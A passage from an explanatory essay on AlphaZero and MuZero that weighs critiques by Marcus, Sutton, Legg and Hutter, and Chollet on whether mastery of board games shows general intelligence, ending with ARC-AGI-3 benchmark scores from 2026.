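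AlphaZero first outperformed Stockfish after four hours of training. Romstad called this figure highly misleading because of the amount of hardware involved. The figure also comes from games played at one second per move, so it does not mean that AlphaZero could have won the three-hour match at that point in its training.

Daylen Yang, a contributor to Stockfish, told Scientific American (*“Superhuman” AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games*) that AlphaZero could learn chess knowledge automatically, "at least if you have Google’s 5,000 TPUs". Julian Togelius, who studies game-playing AI at New York University, praised the algorithm as clever but had the same reservation about hardware (NYU Tandon, *DeepMind’s Go playing software can now beat you at two more games*).

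The amount of training AlphaZero required matters for DeepMind's wider plan as well as for hobbyists. AlphaZero needed tens of millions of games to learn chess, which was practical only because a computer can play a game quickly and score it without error. A laboratory could not run tens of millions of experiments on cells or patients to learn in the same way, unless it had an accurate simulation.

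Silver and colleagues repeated the training several times from different random starting points, and AlphaZero reached similar strength each time.

### The claim about games and the claim about intelligence

Silver and colleagues ended the *Science* paper by saying that their results brought AI "a step closer" to "a general game-playing system that can learn to master any game". This claim was limited to games and was more cautious than the preprint. The preprint's abstract described superhuman performance "in many challenging domains", and the preprint also noted that traditional chess programs could not generalise to other "problems" without much human effort. The journal version replaced both "domains" and "problems" with "games".

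Chess, shogi and Go are a small sample of all games. All three are board games in which two players take turns, both see the whole position, and there is no element of chance. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, describes the result as a form of general learning, "albeit limited to three games".

The method would probably work on other games of this class. Julian Schrittwieser, one of the developers, told *Popular Science* ("When it comes to board games, humans don't stand a chance") that AlphaZero could learn Hex with "no problem", and Anthony, Tian and Barber had already used a similar method on it. The matches give much less reason to expect success at poker, with its hidden cards, or at the video game StarCraft II, where several players act at once and see only part of the map.

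On DeepMind's blog, Silver and colleagues wrote that AI systems often fail on "even slightly modified tasks", and that AlphaZero's mastery of three games was an important step towards overcoming this problem. They added that AlphaZero and early results from AlphaFold gave them confidence in their mission to build general-purpose learning systems for science.

In these matches, DeepMind never changed a rule or the size of the board to see whether a trained player could adapt, and each network played only its own game. The results are good evidence that the training method is flexible within one class of games, but no evidence that the player it produces is flexible.

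The matches also did not test whether AlphaZero could work out the rules of a game, because DeepMind gave it the rules. AlphaZero had no opportunity to use what it learned in one game to learn another faster, which researchers call transfer. *Learning to Play* makes the same point about transfer, but suggests that the network's structure must contain some element of general learning, since the same design worked for all three games. The match results cannot show how the method would do at a task without a winner, such as deciding which scientific question to study.

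*Science* published two commentaries alongside the paper. In one, Murray Campbell, an IBM researcher who had helped build Deep Blue, wrote that the work had "closed a multi-decade chapter in AI research" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2018). According to Fortune (2018), he added that researchers needed "a new generation of games". Campbell thought board games had been a sensible place to start because all the information is visible, and he named poker and multiplayer video games as harder challenges. He told Popular Science that researchers had studied games as a constrained setting in which they could make progress, never for their own sake.

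Garry Kasparov was more enthusiastic, writing in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning* (2018) that AlphaZero "shows us that machines can be the experts, not merely expert tools". He admired how it gave up pieces for activity, which reminded him of his own style, and thought the approach might work in any field "where virtual knowledge can be generated". That condition excludes many fields, and is close to Hassabis's own requirement that a suitable problem should come with plenty of data or a simulator. Kasparov also warned that a learning system may miss exceptions to its own rules, even in chess.

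In his editorial, Kasparov gave a reason to be cautious about what a win can prove. After Deep Blue beat him in 1997, he recalled, many AI researchers were dismayed that a machine could defeat the world champion without any profound insight into computation. Deep Blue succeeded through a simple search method and faster chips. AlphaZero's achievement is different because it learned its chess, but one has to look at the design to know that, since the scores would be equally impressive if people had written all its chess knowledge by hand.

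### Reproduction by other developers

DeepMind published pseudocode for AlphaZero but did not release the program or its trained networks. In the forum thread *Alphazero news* (2018), Daniel Shawul asked for both, saying that many people would not be satisfied with DeepMind's in-house tests. A member of the team answered that the code was closely tied to Google's systems and that the ideas mattered more than the implementation.

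Other developers resolved much of this doubt by building their own versions. Romstad had suggested in 2017 that an open-source project might manage the training with a large network of volunteers' computers, and Leela Chess Zero's developers did this. In the TCEC final that ended in February 2019, Leela lost to Stockfish with 9 wins, 81 draws and 10 losses, according to Chessdom's table of finals. It then won two of the next three seasons. Stockfish still used an evaluation function written and tuned by hand, so these matches, played on a neutral organiser's machines, confirmed that a program trained by AlphaZero's method could beat the best traditional engine.

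Leela developed some of the same habits as AlphaZero. Pete pointed out that both programs tend to push a lone pawn deep into the opponent's position to restrict the opposing pieces, and that they seem to have learned this independently.

In Go, researchers at Facebook built ELF OpenGo, an open-source version of AlphaZero, and reported in 2019 that it had won all 20 of its games against top professionals. Training it took about two weeks on thousands of graphics processors. The same year, David Wu reported that his program KataGo had overtaken ELF OpenGo after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Some of Wu's improvements were specific to Go and others were general. AlphaZero therefore needed so much computation partly because it was an early version of the method, and later developers could greatly reduce the amount.

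### Chess engines since AlphaZero

Stockfish's developers responded by borrowing AlphaZero's central idea, and in 2020 they added a small neural network that evaluates positions and is fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. They kept Stockfish's alpha-beta search, which looks at enormous numbers of continuations and skips those that cannot affect the choice of move. In 2024 they removed the handwritten evaluation altogether, according to the release notes for Stockfish 16.1.

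Leela has also been used to train its rival, Stockfish. The developers of Stockfish 19, released in 2026, trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions, all of which they had first rescored with a strong Leela network. How Stockfish evaluates positions therefore depends partly on a program that learned by AlphaZero's method.

The combination has been very successful. Stockfish has won the last 12 TCEC seasons listed in Chessdom's table, with Leela as runner-up in ten of them. In the latest of these finals, completed in April 2026, Stockfish beat a newer engine called Reckless 59 to 41.

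Stockfish's lead is not overwhelming in every event. Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7* reports that Leela finished a point ahead of Stockfish 17. On the September 2026 rating list for Fischer Random, a form of chess that shuffles the starting position of the pieces, Reckless was at 4,101, Stockfish 18 at 4,093 and Leela at 4,080, with overlapping margins of error (CCRL, 2026). Stockfish's developers rate version 19 up to 44 Elo points higher than version 18. On these results, Stockfish is the best candidate for the strongest chess engine at present.

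Win counts from recent finals cannot be compared with AlphaZero's. The African Chess Confederation explained in a report on an earlier final that top engines now draw so often from normal positions that organisers use openings that strongly favour one side. The two programs take turns playing that side. Stockfish could therefore lose 23 games to Reckless and still win the match comfortably, while AlphaZero lost only six games in a thousand.

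AlphaZero would very probably lose to today's Stockfish. In 2018 it led Stockfish by 52 Elo points. Stockfish's developers have since reported gains about that large for single major releases, including up to 50 points for Stockfish 16 and up to 46 for Stockfish 18. There have been many such releases, although test conditions differ too much to add their gains together. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18 also examines more than 500 million positions a second, about eight times as many as Stockfish did in its match with AlphaZero.

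Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaZero's success called into question the belief that alpha-beta search was inherently better for chess and shogi. The later record in chess suggests that the learned evaluation mattered more than the change of search method, because Stockfish regained a clear lead after it adopted a learned evaluation but kept alpha-beta search.

The same record is a reason not to measure generality by chess strength. Years of tuning for chess have gone into Stockfish's search, and the program cannot play Go. Leela usually comes second, even though its developers started from a method that also works for Go and shogi.

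## How much human knowledge was built in

DeepMind described AlphaZero as learning tabula rasa (from a blank slate), without human games or any knowledge beyond the rules. This claim matters for the founders' plan because a method that lets a nearly blank program teach itself three difficult games might also learn many other things. But if AlphaZero's strength came largely from what people put into it, each new kind of problem may need more human design.

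Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, concluded in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that DeepMind had overstated the claim. He discussed AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero together, calling them a marvel of engineering and disputing only what they showed about learning.

### Marcus's four ingredients

Marcus proposed treating the mental abilities of any animal or machine as a function of four things:

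cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for the algorithms a system has before it learns anything, *r* for the formats it uses to represent information, *k* for its prior knowledge and *e* for its experience. Marcus calls *a*, *r* and *k* innate. In a true blank slate, *k* and *r* would be zero, *a* would be minimal, and everything else would come from experience. The minimal *a* might be just a rule for adjusting a network's values after a reward.

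No working system is that empty. Marcus cited the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result about learning algorithms, to show that a cannot be zero, and a 1992 paper by Stuart Geman and colleagues to show the same for r. The formula helps sort the parts of a system but gives no way to measure them.

### What DeepMind's programmers supplied

Marcus identified several parts that DeepMind's programmers had designed and the programs had not learned:

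- Monte Carlo tree search, which almost every Go program of the previous decade had used. Marcus counted it under both a and r, because it combines a procedure with a tree-shaped way of storing positions.
- The network's convolutional layers.
- The rules and the layout of the board, which AlphaGo Zero did not have to work out from images or from watching games.
- The use of the Go board's symmetries. DeepMind left them out for chess, and Marcus noted that people had presumably made that choice too.

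He added that most of the AlphaGo Zero paper's 17 authors, including the European champion Fan Hui, knew Go well. This is weaker evidence, because a designer's expertise matters only if some of it ends up in the program.

DeepMind had disclosed most of these items. In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge that someone would have to replace before the program could learn another game: the rules, the scoring system for training games, the grid-shaped input and the symmetries of the board. They gave a similar list in the AlphaZero preprint, omitting the symmetries but adding two small hints about each game, the typical number of legal moves and game length.

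Neither list includes tree search, because DeepMind counted only knowledge about particular games. By that standard, AlphaGo Zero had very little built in. Its search even allowed moves that fill in the player's own eyes (the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive), which all earlier programs had excluded. Marcus counted everything the program did not learn, so by his standard AlphaGo Zero was not a blank slate, and the phrase "without human knowledge" in the paper's title was wrong.

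### The comparison with the Atari program

Marcus argued that AlphaGo Zero's built-in parts made a difference by comparing it with DQN, DeepMind's earlier Atari program. DQN had no game rules, tree search, game-specific input format or training data enlarged by symmetries, so it was much closer to a blank slate. Marcus reasoned that if DQN could not have reached the top level at Go, AlphaGo Zero's strength must have come partly from the structure DQN lacked.

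He also suspected that DeepMind had tried DQN on Go, seen it fail and not reported the result. His only reason was that the trial would have been easy to run, so this is conjecture. His argument requires only that DQN would have done much worse, which is a reasonable assumption. Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind later wrote that methods like DQN, which learn without a model for planning, were far from the state of the art in chess and Go.

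However, DQN and AlphaGo Zero differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which parts mattered. Tests that change one part at a time are more informative. Without search, the trained AlphaGo Zero was more than 2,100 Elo points weaker. Silver and colleagues also trained four versions of the network on the same self-play games. Adding residual connections, which are shortcuts through the network, improved play by over 600 Elo points, about as much as merging the policy and value networks did.

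These results support Marcus's claim that the designers' choices contributed a great deal to the program's strength. But the choices with the largest measured effects were general techniques rather than knowledge about Go. DeepMind took the residual design from image recognition, and tree search works for many games.

All four networks were convolutional, so the experiment did not measure the value of convolution. Marcus wrote that he would be astonished if a version without convolution or an equivalent could play as well after a similar amount of training.

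### How far success at games generalises

Marcus described DeepMind's strategy as reductive, meaning that the company first built a system that performed extremely well and then removed as much built-in machinery as possible. He admired the work but argued that if a small set of parts is enough for one narrow class of tasks, it will probably do well on other tasks in that class and worse on tasks that differ more.

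Marcus defined AlphaZero's class of games as two-player, zero-sum, deterministic, discrete games of perfect information. In these games, one side's gain is the other's loss, chance plays no part, and players make separate moves rather than continuous movements. By contrast, the strategy game Civilization requires players to weigh investments under uncertainty, Diplomacy requires them to form coalitions, and charades requires acting and language. Marcus noted that the poker program DeepStack had needed built-in structure that was related to AlphaZero's but different.

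He thought even a system that played both board games and Atari games would probably need more built-in machinery than either of DeepMind's programs had. DeepMind tested something close to this prediction within two years.

### Learning without human games

The AlphaGo Zero paper includes a direct test of learning from human games. Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same architecture, to predict the moves of strong human players in games from the KGS Go server. It predicted 60.4 per cent of moves correctly, more than any earlier program. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero and at first played better too, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

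The test shows that AlphaGo Zero did not need human games and that imitation alone produced a weaker player. DeepMind's AlphaGo Master is better evidence on whether human games would still help as a starting point, which the test does not show. Master used the same network architecture and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it began by learning from human games and kept the handwritten Go features and quick playouts of the earlier AlphaGo. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11.

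Master had several kinds of human help, so the match does not show that any one of them did harm. But human games probably gave it no large lasting advantage, since a program without them beat it so easily. The computer scientist Satinder Singh concluded more generally, in a *Nature* commentary quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), that reinforcement learning systems "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise".

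This result weakens Marcus's argument less than it may seem to. In his formula, human games count as experience because a program has to learn from them. Removing them did not change AlphaGo Zero's search, network design or rules.

### Training without the Go symmetries

AlphaZero did not use the symmetries of the Go board, which Marcus counted as innate, but it still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues concluded that a general approach could match one that exploited symmetry.

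AlphaZero also trained on more data. Each of its updates used 4,096 positions, twice as many as AlphaGo Zero's. In the preprint's version of the match, AlphaZero had learned from 21 million games of self-play and its opponent from 4.9 million. The additional experience (Marcus's e) could therefore have made up for the missing knowledge (his k).

Leaving out human knowledge and training on more games works well when a computer can generate games easily. David Wu, who had far less hardware than DeepMind, built aids specific to Go into KataGo so that it could learn from fewer games.

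### How MuZero replaced the rules

AlphaZero still needed a complete set of rules for its search. Schrittwieser and colleagues saw this as a serious obstacle to using such programs in fields like robotics and industrial control, where nobody has a perfect simulator. Their program MuZero, presented in a 2019 preprint and published in *Nature* in 2020, learns its own model of the game instead.

MuZero consists of three functions, all of them neural networks:

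s₀ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

r, s′ = g(s, a)

p, v = f(s)

MuZero's function h turns observations, such as board positions or screen images, into a set of numbers s₀, called a hidden state. The function g takes a hidden state s and a possible action a, and predicts the immediate reward r and the next hidden state s′. The function f produces a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. MuZero looks several moves ahead by applying g repeatedly, so its search goes through hidden states instead of real positions.

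During training, MuZero starts from a position in a game it has already played and applies its learned dynamics function, g, to the next five actions. At each step it compares its predictions with the reward it received, the move probabilities from its search and the later result. The hidden state only has to contain whatever helps predict those three quantities, so it doesn't need to resemble the board.

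AlphaZero's search used the rules for three purposes, and MuZero handles each of them differently:

| Purpose | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the position after a move | Applies the rules | Predicts the next hidden state |
| Excluding illegal moves | Checks every position in the tree | Receives the legal moves for the current position only, and learns to avoid the rest |
| Recognising the end of a game | Stops there and uses the true result | May search past the end, but learns to keep predicting the same value |

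MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, with a smaller network for each evaluation. Its model of Go was also reliable in longer searches than the ones it trained with, which took about 0.1 seconds. MuZero still performed as well as a program with the exact rules when both had up to ten seconds per move.

### MuZero on Atari games

The researchers also trained MuZero on 57 Atari games, which are far outside the class Marcus had defined. They have one player, the program sees only the screen, and points can arrive at any time. On the scale used in the paper, random play scores 0 per cent and a human tester 100 per cent. MuZero's median score was 2,041 per cent, compared with 1,921 per cent for R2D2, the best earlier program, which did not plan ahead. MuZero outscored R2D2 in 42 games and the human testers in 51.

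MuZero scored no points in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester scored 4,753 and R2D2 scored 2,061. The player has to complete a long series of exact actions before earning any points, so a program that learns from rewards has almost nothing to learn from. MuZero also scored zero in Pitfall, another exploration game.

Marcus had written that tree search was of little value in Atari games, and he was partly right. After MuZero was trained, more search raised its scores only slightly, and the gains stopped at about 100 simulations per move. In Ms. Pacman, however, versions that searched more during training learned faster and scored much higher.

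### What MuZero still had built in

The objection that AlphaZero's search depended on known rules does not apply to MuZero, but people still built other knowledge into it. They designed the tree search and the convolutional network, and wrote the encodings for each board game. For chess, they lengthened the input from 8 past positions to 100 so that the network could predict draws correctly, which required them to know the rules about draws. They also used different settings for board games and Atari games, including 800 simulations per move for board games and 50 for Atari.

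| | DQN | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Convolutional layers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rules within the search | No search | Yes | Yes | No |
| Game-specific input format | No | Yes | Yes | For board games |
| Go symmetries | No | Yes | No | No |
| Separate network for each game | Yes | Go only | Yes | Yes |

DeepMind again trained a separate network for each game, so MuZero's results are not evidence that learning transfers from one game to another. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not address games with hidden information, such as poker, and left adding chance events to the learned model for future work.

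MuZero also needed a simulator that already followed the rules, since it could learn only by playing real games on a computer that accepted its moves and reported the results. It used 20 billion frames of experience for each Atari game, more than ten years of continuous play at the normal 60 frames a second. MuZero Reanalyze, a version that needed less play because it went back over old games with its latest network, used about 39 days of play per game and reached a median score of 731 per cent. Like AlphaZero, both versions relied on a fast simulator for this much practice.

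### The case for building in less

On 5 October 2017, two weeks before *Nature* published the AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver and colleagues, Marcus debated Yann LeCun at NYU about built-in knowledge. LeCun, best known for convolutional networks, worked at NYU and at Facebook's AI laboratory. The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness announced the debate as *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?* and compared it to the old dispute over nature and nurture. LeCun's side held that general mechanisms for learning from the environment would matter most, while Marcus's side held that AI systems would remain limited without much more innate machinery for particular domains.

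Marcus proposed ten things designers might build in, including ways to represent objects, places and causes, and the ability to weigh costs against benefits. By Marcus' account, LeCun replied that none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus found this odd, because LeCun had argued in his early work on convolution that a network generalises better when it has more built-in knowledge.

Four months later, LeCun explained his position in a discussion with the Stanford professor Christopher Manning, described in *Deep learning structure and innate priors* (See, 2018). He called structure a "necessary evil" because any built-in assumption is wrong for some of the data. He said convolutional networks might be obsolete in ten years, and that a similar network without the built-in constraints would work just as well but take longer to train. Manning called structure a "necessary good" because it lets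 a system learn more from less data. The two claims are compatible and differ mainly on whether data and computing time will be scarce.

LeCun did not defend AlphaZero's method as a complete route to AGI. In his slides *A Path to AI* (2017), he wrote that machines lacked common sense and would have to acquire it by observing how the world works. At Stanford he said that AI systems should learn by constantly predicting "everything from everything" instead of relying on occasional rewards for particular tasks. In a November 2018 exchange with Marcus, covered in The Next Web's *World renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter* (2018), he agreed that something was missing from deep learning (learning with many-layered neural networks). But he still expected deep learning to be part of the solution.

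Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from the history of AI for building in less human knowledge in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He wrote that researchers often put their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first, but that progress later levels off and the breakthrough comes from a general method that can use more computation as it becomes cheaper. In chess, Deep Blue's massive search outperformed programs that relied on human understanding of the game. In Go, researchers spent years trying to use human knowledge to avoid search, but the successful programs used large-scale search and self-play. Sutton described a similar pattern in speech recognition and computer vision.

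Sutton concluded that designers should build in only methods for discovering things, not their own ideas about space, objects, other agents or symmetries. Several of these ideas are close to items on Marcus's list. But Sutton favoured two methods, search and learning, and Marcus counted tree search as built-in structure. AlphaZero therefore fits both accounts, because it relies on a powerful search designed by people, as Marcus said, and that search is general and makes good use of computation, as Sutton wanted.

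The sequence from AlphaGo to MuZero fits Sutton's lesson well, since DeepMind kept removing game-specific knowledge without making its programs weaker. The lesson is less helpful where experience is hard to get, because Sutton assumes that computation will keep growing and can make up for what designers leave out. Marcus gave the example of a baby ibex on a cliff, which is safer if it is born with some ability to walk than if it has to learn everything by falling.

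### Which of Marcus's points have held

Marcus was right that AlphaZero was not a literal blank slate, and neither was MuZero. He was also right that built-in structure explained part of their success, although the evidence is much stronger for search and network design than for knowledge of particular games.

Marcus was wrong in one prediction, which he considered indisputable: that DeepMind was unlikely to do as well if it really removed the human knowledge it claimed to have removed. MuZero later played as well as AlphaZero without using the games' rules in its search. It also handled both board games and Atari games with one algorithm. Marcus had expected such a system to need more built-in machinery than either DQN or AlphaZero. MuZero needed more than DQN but, for board games, less than AlphaZero.

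His complaint that the programs could not learn the rules of a game is true of AlphaZero but not of the later MuZero. People still learn rules far more quickly, often from a few minutes' explanation.

He was right in 2018 that a method's success on some tasks does not establish that it will work on others, and he still is. MuZero's success at Atari extended the range of tasks on which the method works, but DeepMind had to run the experiment to find that out, because success at chess could not have established it. The Atari result also does not establish that the method works on poker or in a laboratory.

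Marcus admitted that his positive case, that AI needs more innate machinery, was weaker than his criticism of DeepMind. The case also depends on what counts as innate. In *5 myths about learning and innateness* (2022), he denied that believing in innateness requires believing in innate knowledge of particular domains. Under that broad definition, tree search and convolution support his case, but Sutton's general methods would also count as innate machinery. These programs give little support to the narrower claim that designers must supply concepts such as objects and causes, because they did not need those concepts to master board games. Their success doesn't refute the claim either, because a player can win at Go without knowing anything about physical objects.

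## Theoretical arguments about games and general intelligence

Marcus's criticism was about how much of AlphaZero's ability came from its designers. Other researchers first asked what intelligence is, then used their answers to judge how much a system's skill at games can prove. Under one definition, that skill proves almost nothing. But AlphaZero's lead developer has argued that the way it learned Go is a small example of how general intelligence could arise.

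### Universal intelligence

Before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg worked with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter on a definition of intelligence for any agent, human or machine. They compared dozens of existing definitions and found a common core, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, expressed this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> · V(π, μ)

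- π is the agent, which can be anything that chooses its next action on the basis of what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
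- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

Legg and Hutter could not give infinitely many environments equal weight, so they relied on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Each additional bit in the shortest program that describes an environment halves that environment's weight.

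Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for a simple button-pressing game is 10 bits long and the shortest for chess is 300. The button game then has a weight of 2<sup>−10</sup>, or about 0.001, and chess has a weight of 2<sup>−300</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>−91</sup>. An agent that goes from losing every game of chess to playing perfectly adds 5 × 10<sup>−91</sup> to its total. An agent that improves its score at the button game from 0.50 to 0.51 adds about 0.00001, roughly 10<sup>85</sup> times as much. Mastering shogi and Go too, if their programs were as long as the one for chess, would only triple the gain from chess.

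Universal intelligence is an agent's performance across all environments, with far more weight on simple ones. AlphaZero's trained chess network performs well in one complex environment and is useless in the others, so by this measure it has hardly any intelligence.

Legg and Hutter argued that Deep Blue would score lower on their measure of intelligence than a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions brought rewards, repeats the best one 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. The learner would play terrible chess, but it would pick up simple patterns in many environments that Deep Blue would miss.

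Assessing AlphaZero's learning method instead of one trained network would be fairer to DeepMind. However, an agent in Legg and Hutter's framework receives only observations and rewards, whereas AlphaZero needs the rules before it can start learning. MuZero comes closer to fitting the framework because it learns its own model of the game. Even so, a method that needs millions of practice games would do badly in environments that give most of their reward early, since early losses count too.

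The formula is hard to turn into a practical test because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, which means that no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg, by then at DeepMind, and Veness acknowledged this problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and worked on an approximation. Legg and Hutter had earlier defended the definition by comparing it to the definition of a random sequence, which is precise even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern.

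The score also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer on which the programs run. Changing the machine changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, but this can reverse a ranking. On a machine with a built-in instruction for chess, the chess program might be 5 bits long and the button game's program 12. Chess would then have a weight of 1/32 and the button game 1/4,096, so a chess specialist could outrank an agent that had mastered only the button game. Legg and Hutter suggested allowing only very simple reference machines, but admitted that nobody had found an elegant solution.

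A more recent paper, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), criticizes the weights themselves. It supports measuring intelligence by how well an agent makes decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the formula. The choice of weights matters for DeepMind's plan because the formula gives less weight to problems that take more bits to describe. Chess gets a tiny weight, and a realistic problem in medicine would get a much smaller one. A system that could cure every cancer and do nothing else would therefore score even closer to zero than a chess program.

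Universal intelligence is therefore different from AGI in the sense of matching human abilities. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain specialises in processing information from the human senses. The formula gives a good reason not to infer generality from success at three games, but it does not measure how close AlphaZero came to human-like intelligence.

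### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics think that no system can be general. They cite a theorem, published by David Wolpert and William Macready in 1997, that any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems, weighted equally.

Suppose, for example, that a searcher is looking for prizes in three boxes, each of which may or may not contain one, with all eight arrangements equally likely. The searcher opens the first box and finds it empty. Of the four arrangements that remain, two have a prize in the second box and two have one in the third, so no rule for choosing the next box is better than any other. If the first two boxes always match, however, the second must also be empty, and a searcher that assumes this will go straight to the third. The assumption helps only because it is true of these boxes. If the first two boxes always differed,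 it would lead the searcher to pass over a prize in the second.

The argument against generality adds a second premise, that a general intelligence would have to outperform other systems across all possible problems. If both premises hold, general intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the theorem does not apply to their measure, which gives simple environments more weight than complex ones. They accepted that a similar limit might exist for agents that a computer could run, but knew of no such result.

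François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, pointed out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that the laws of physics make our universe a specialised environment, so the problems in it are not a uniform sample of all conceivable problems. A learner can do well at a huge range of real tasks if its assumptions fit that environment.

Chollet called human intelligence general only in a limited sense. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points, for example, but when researchers asked them to find the longest route, they did worse than one of the simplest possible rules.

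The theorem implies that AlphaZero's success must depend on some structure that chess, shogi and Go share. One likely candidate is that similar positions tend to have similar values, which allows a network to evaluate positions it has not seen before. In a game where a random table decided the winner of each final position, the network could learn little about one position from another. The theorem rules out success across all games of that kind, but nobody needs to play them. DeepMind and its critics disagree about how many useful problems resemble chess, which the theorem cannot settle.

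### Chollet's case against measuring skill

Chollet's main argument is that a machine's skill at a task its developers knew in advance does not demonstrate intelligence, however difficult the task. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it very well must have learned it using abilities that would also help with other things. Chess skill is therefore good evidence of intelligence in a person, but it may not be in a machine, because developers can build in knowledge of the task, as the makers of Deep Blue did, or supply practically unlimited practice. Either can make a program better at the task without making it better at learning something new.

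Chollet's most extreme example is a program with a table of situations and good responses. In a new situation, the program looks up the most similar stored case and copies the response. With enough data, it could "solve" any video game, although it would hardly generalise at all. Chollet thought the neural networks of 2019 were conceptually similar.

He gave the example of OpenAI Five, a program that trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

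AlphaZero does more than a lookup table could, since nearly every game of chess soon reaches a position that nobody has played before, and AlphaZero still plays well. Chollet called this ability local generalisation, meaning that a system can handle new cases of a task on which it has trained extensively. Above it on his scale are broad generalisation, which covers unforeseen situations across a whole area such as housework, and extreme generalisation, which covers entirely new kinds of task. AlphaZero's match results are evidence only of local generalisation.

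Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

and the full measure is an average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by their importance. Generalisation difficulty is high when the test requires behaviour very different from what was enough in training. Suppose that two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.2. If the first needs experience of 0.3, it scores 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. If the second learns slowly and needs 4.8, it scores 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. The two are equally skilled, but by this measure the first is ten times as intelligent.

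In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a column written as a dialogue, the computer scientist Yuri Gurevich reasonably doubted Chollet's definition. Efficient learning is surely a sign of intelligence, but the ordinary concept may include much more. Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could use to measure progress, and did not claim that his was the one true definition.

### How many games AlphaZero needed

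AlphaZero's chess network learned from 44 million games of self-play. Even at a generous estimate of ten serious games a day for 30 years, a human professional would play about 110,000, so AlphaZero learned from about 400 times as many.

The comparison is slightly unfair to AlphaZero because it became much stronger than any person. It overtook Stockfish after four of its nine hours of training, or about 20 million games if it played at a constant rate, and it must have reached the level of a human professional earlier. But even if that took only a million games, AlphaZero would have played nine times as many as the professional does in a lifetime. People also have advantages that the game count leaves out, since they start with a brain that evolved to handle space, objects and opponents, and they learn from teachers and books.

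A better defence of AlphaZero is that self-play is more like thinking than like gaining experience. AlphaZero knew the rules, so it could generate games by itself, much as a player works through variations without touching the pieces. It learned chess without playing an outside opponent, and on this view the 44 million games it played against itself count as computing time.

Chollet's full formula supports this defence, though it doesn't raise AlphaZero's score. The formula measures knowledge by the length of the shortest program that can do the task and ignores how long that program takes to run. Given unlimited time, a short program could play perfect chess by following every possible line to the end of the game. A system that has the rules therefore starts with nearly all the information it needs, and self-play adds almost none. But the task then has almost no generalisation difficulty,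 so chess would contribute close to nothing to the score of any program that starts with the rules.

The defence fails when a system has no rules or simulator to practise with, because it must then run its trials in the real world, where each one takes time and resources. Chollet's emphasis on efficiency matters most for these tasks, which are much closer than chess to the problems in the second step of DeepMind's plan.

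### Recent systems on the ARC-AGI games

Chollet published a set of puzzles called ARC with his paper. The puzzles require only knowledge that people probably have from birth or soon after, such as ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. The ARC Prize organisation now runs a series of successors called ARC-AGI.

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures how many actions a player needs to solve a game the first time they encounter it. An AI system beats the benchmark if, on average, it is at least as efficient as people in games it has never seen.

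People who took part in ARC Prize's tests attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, and nobody told them the rules. AlphaZero's situation was almost the opposite, because it received the rules and then practised one game for hours on thousands of chips. It could not begin a game like ARC Prize's without being given the rules.

General-purpose AI models did very badly at first. ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, reported scores below 1 per cent for two leading models soon after the launch. Within months the best models had nearly perfect scores, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page:

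| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

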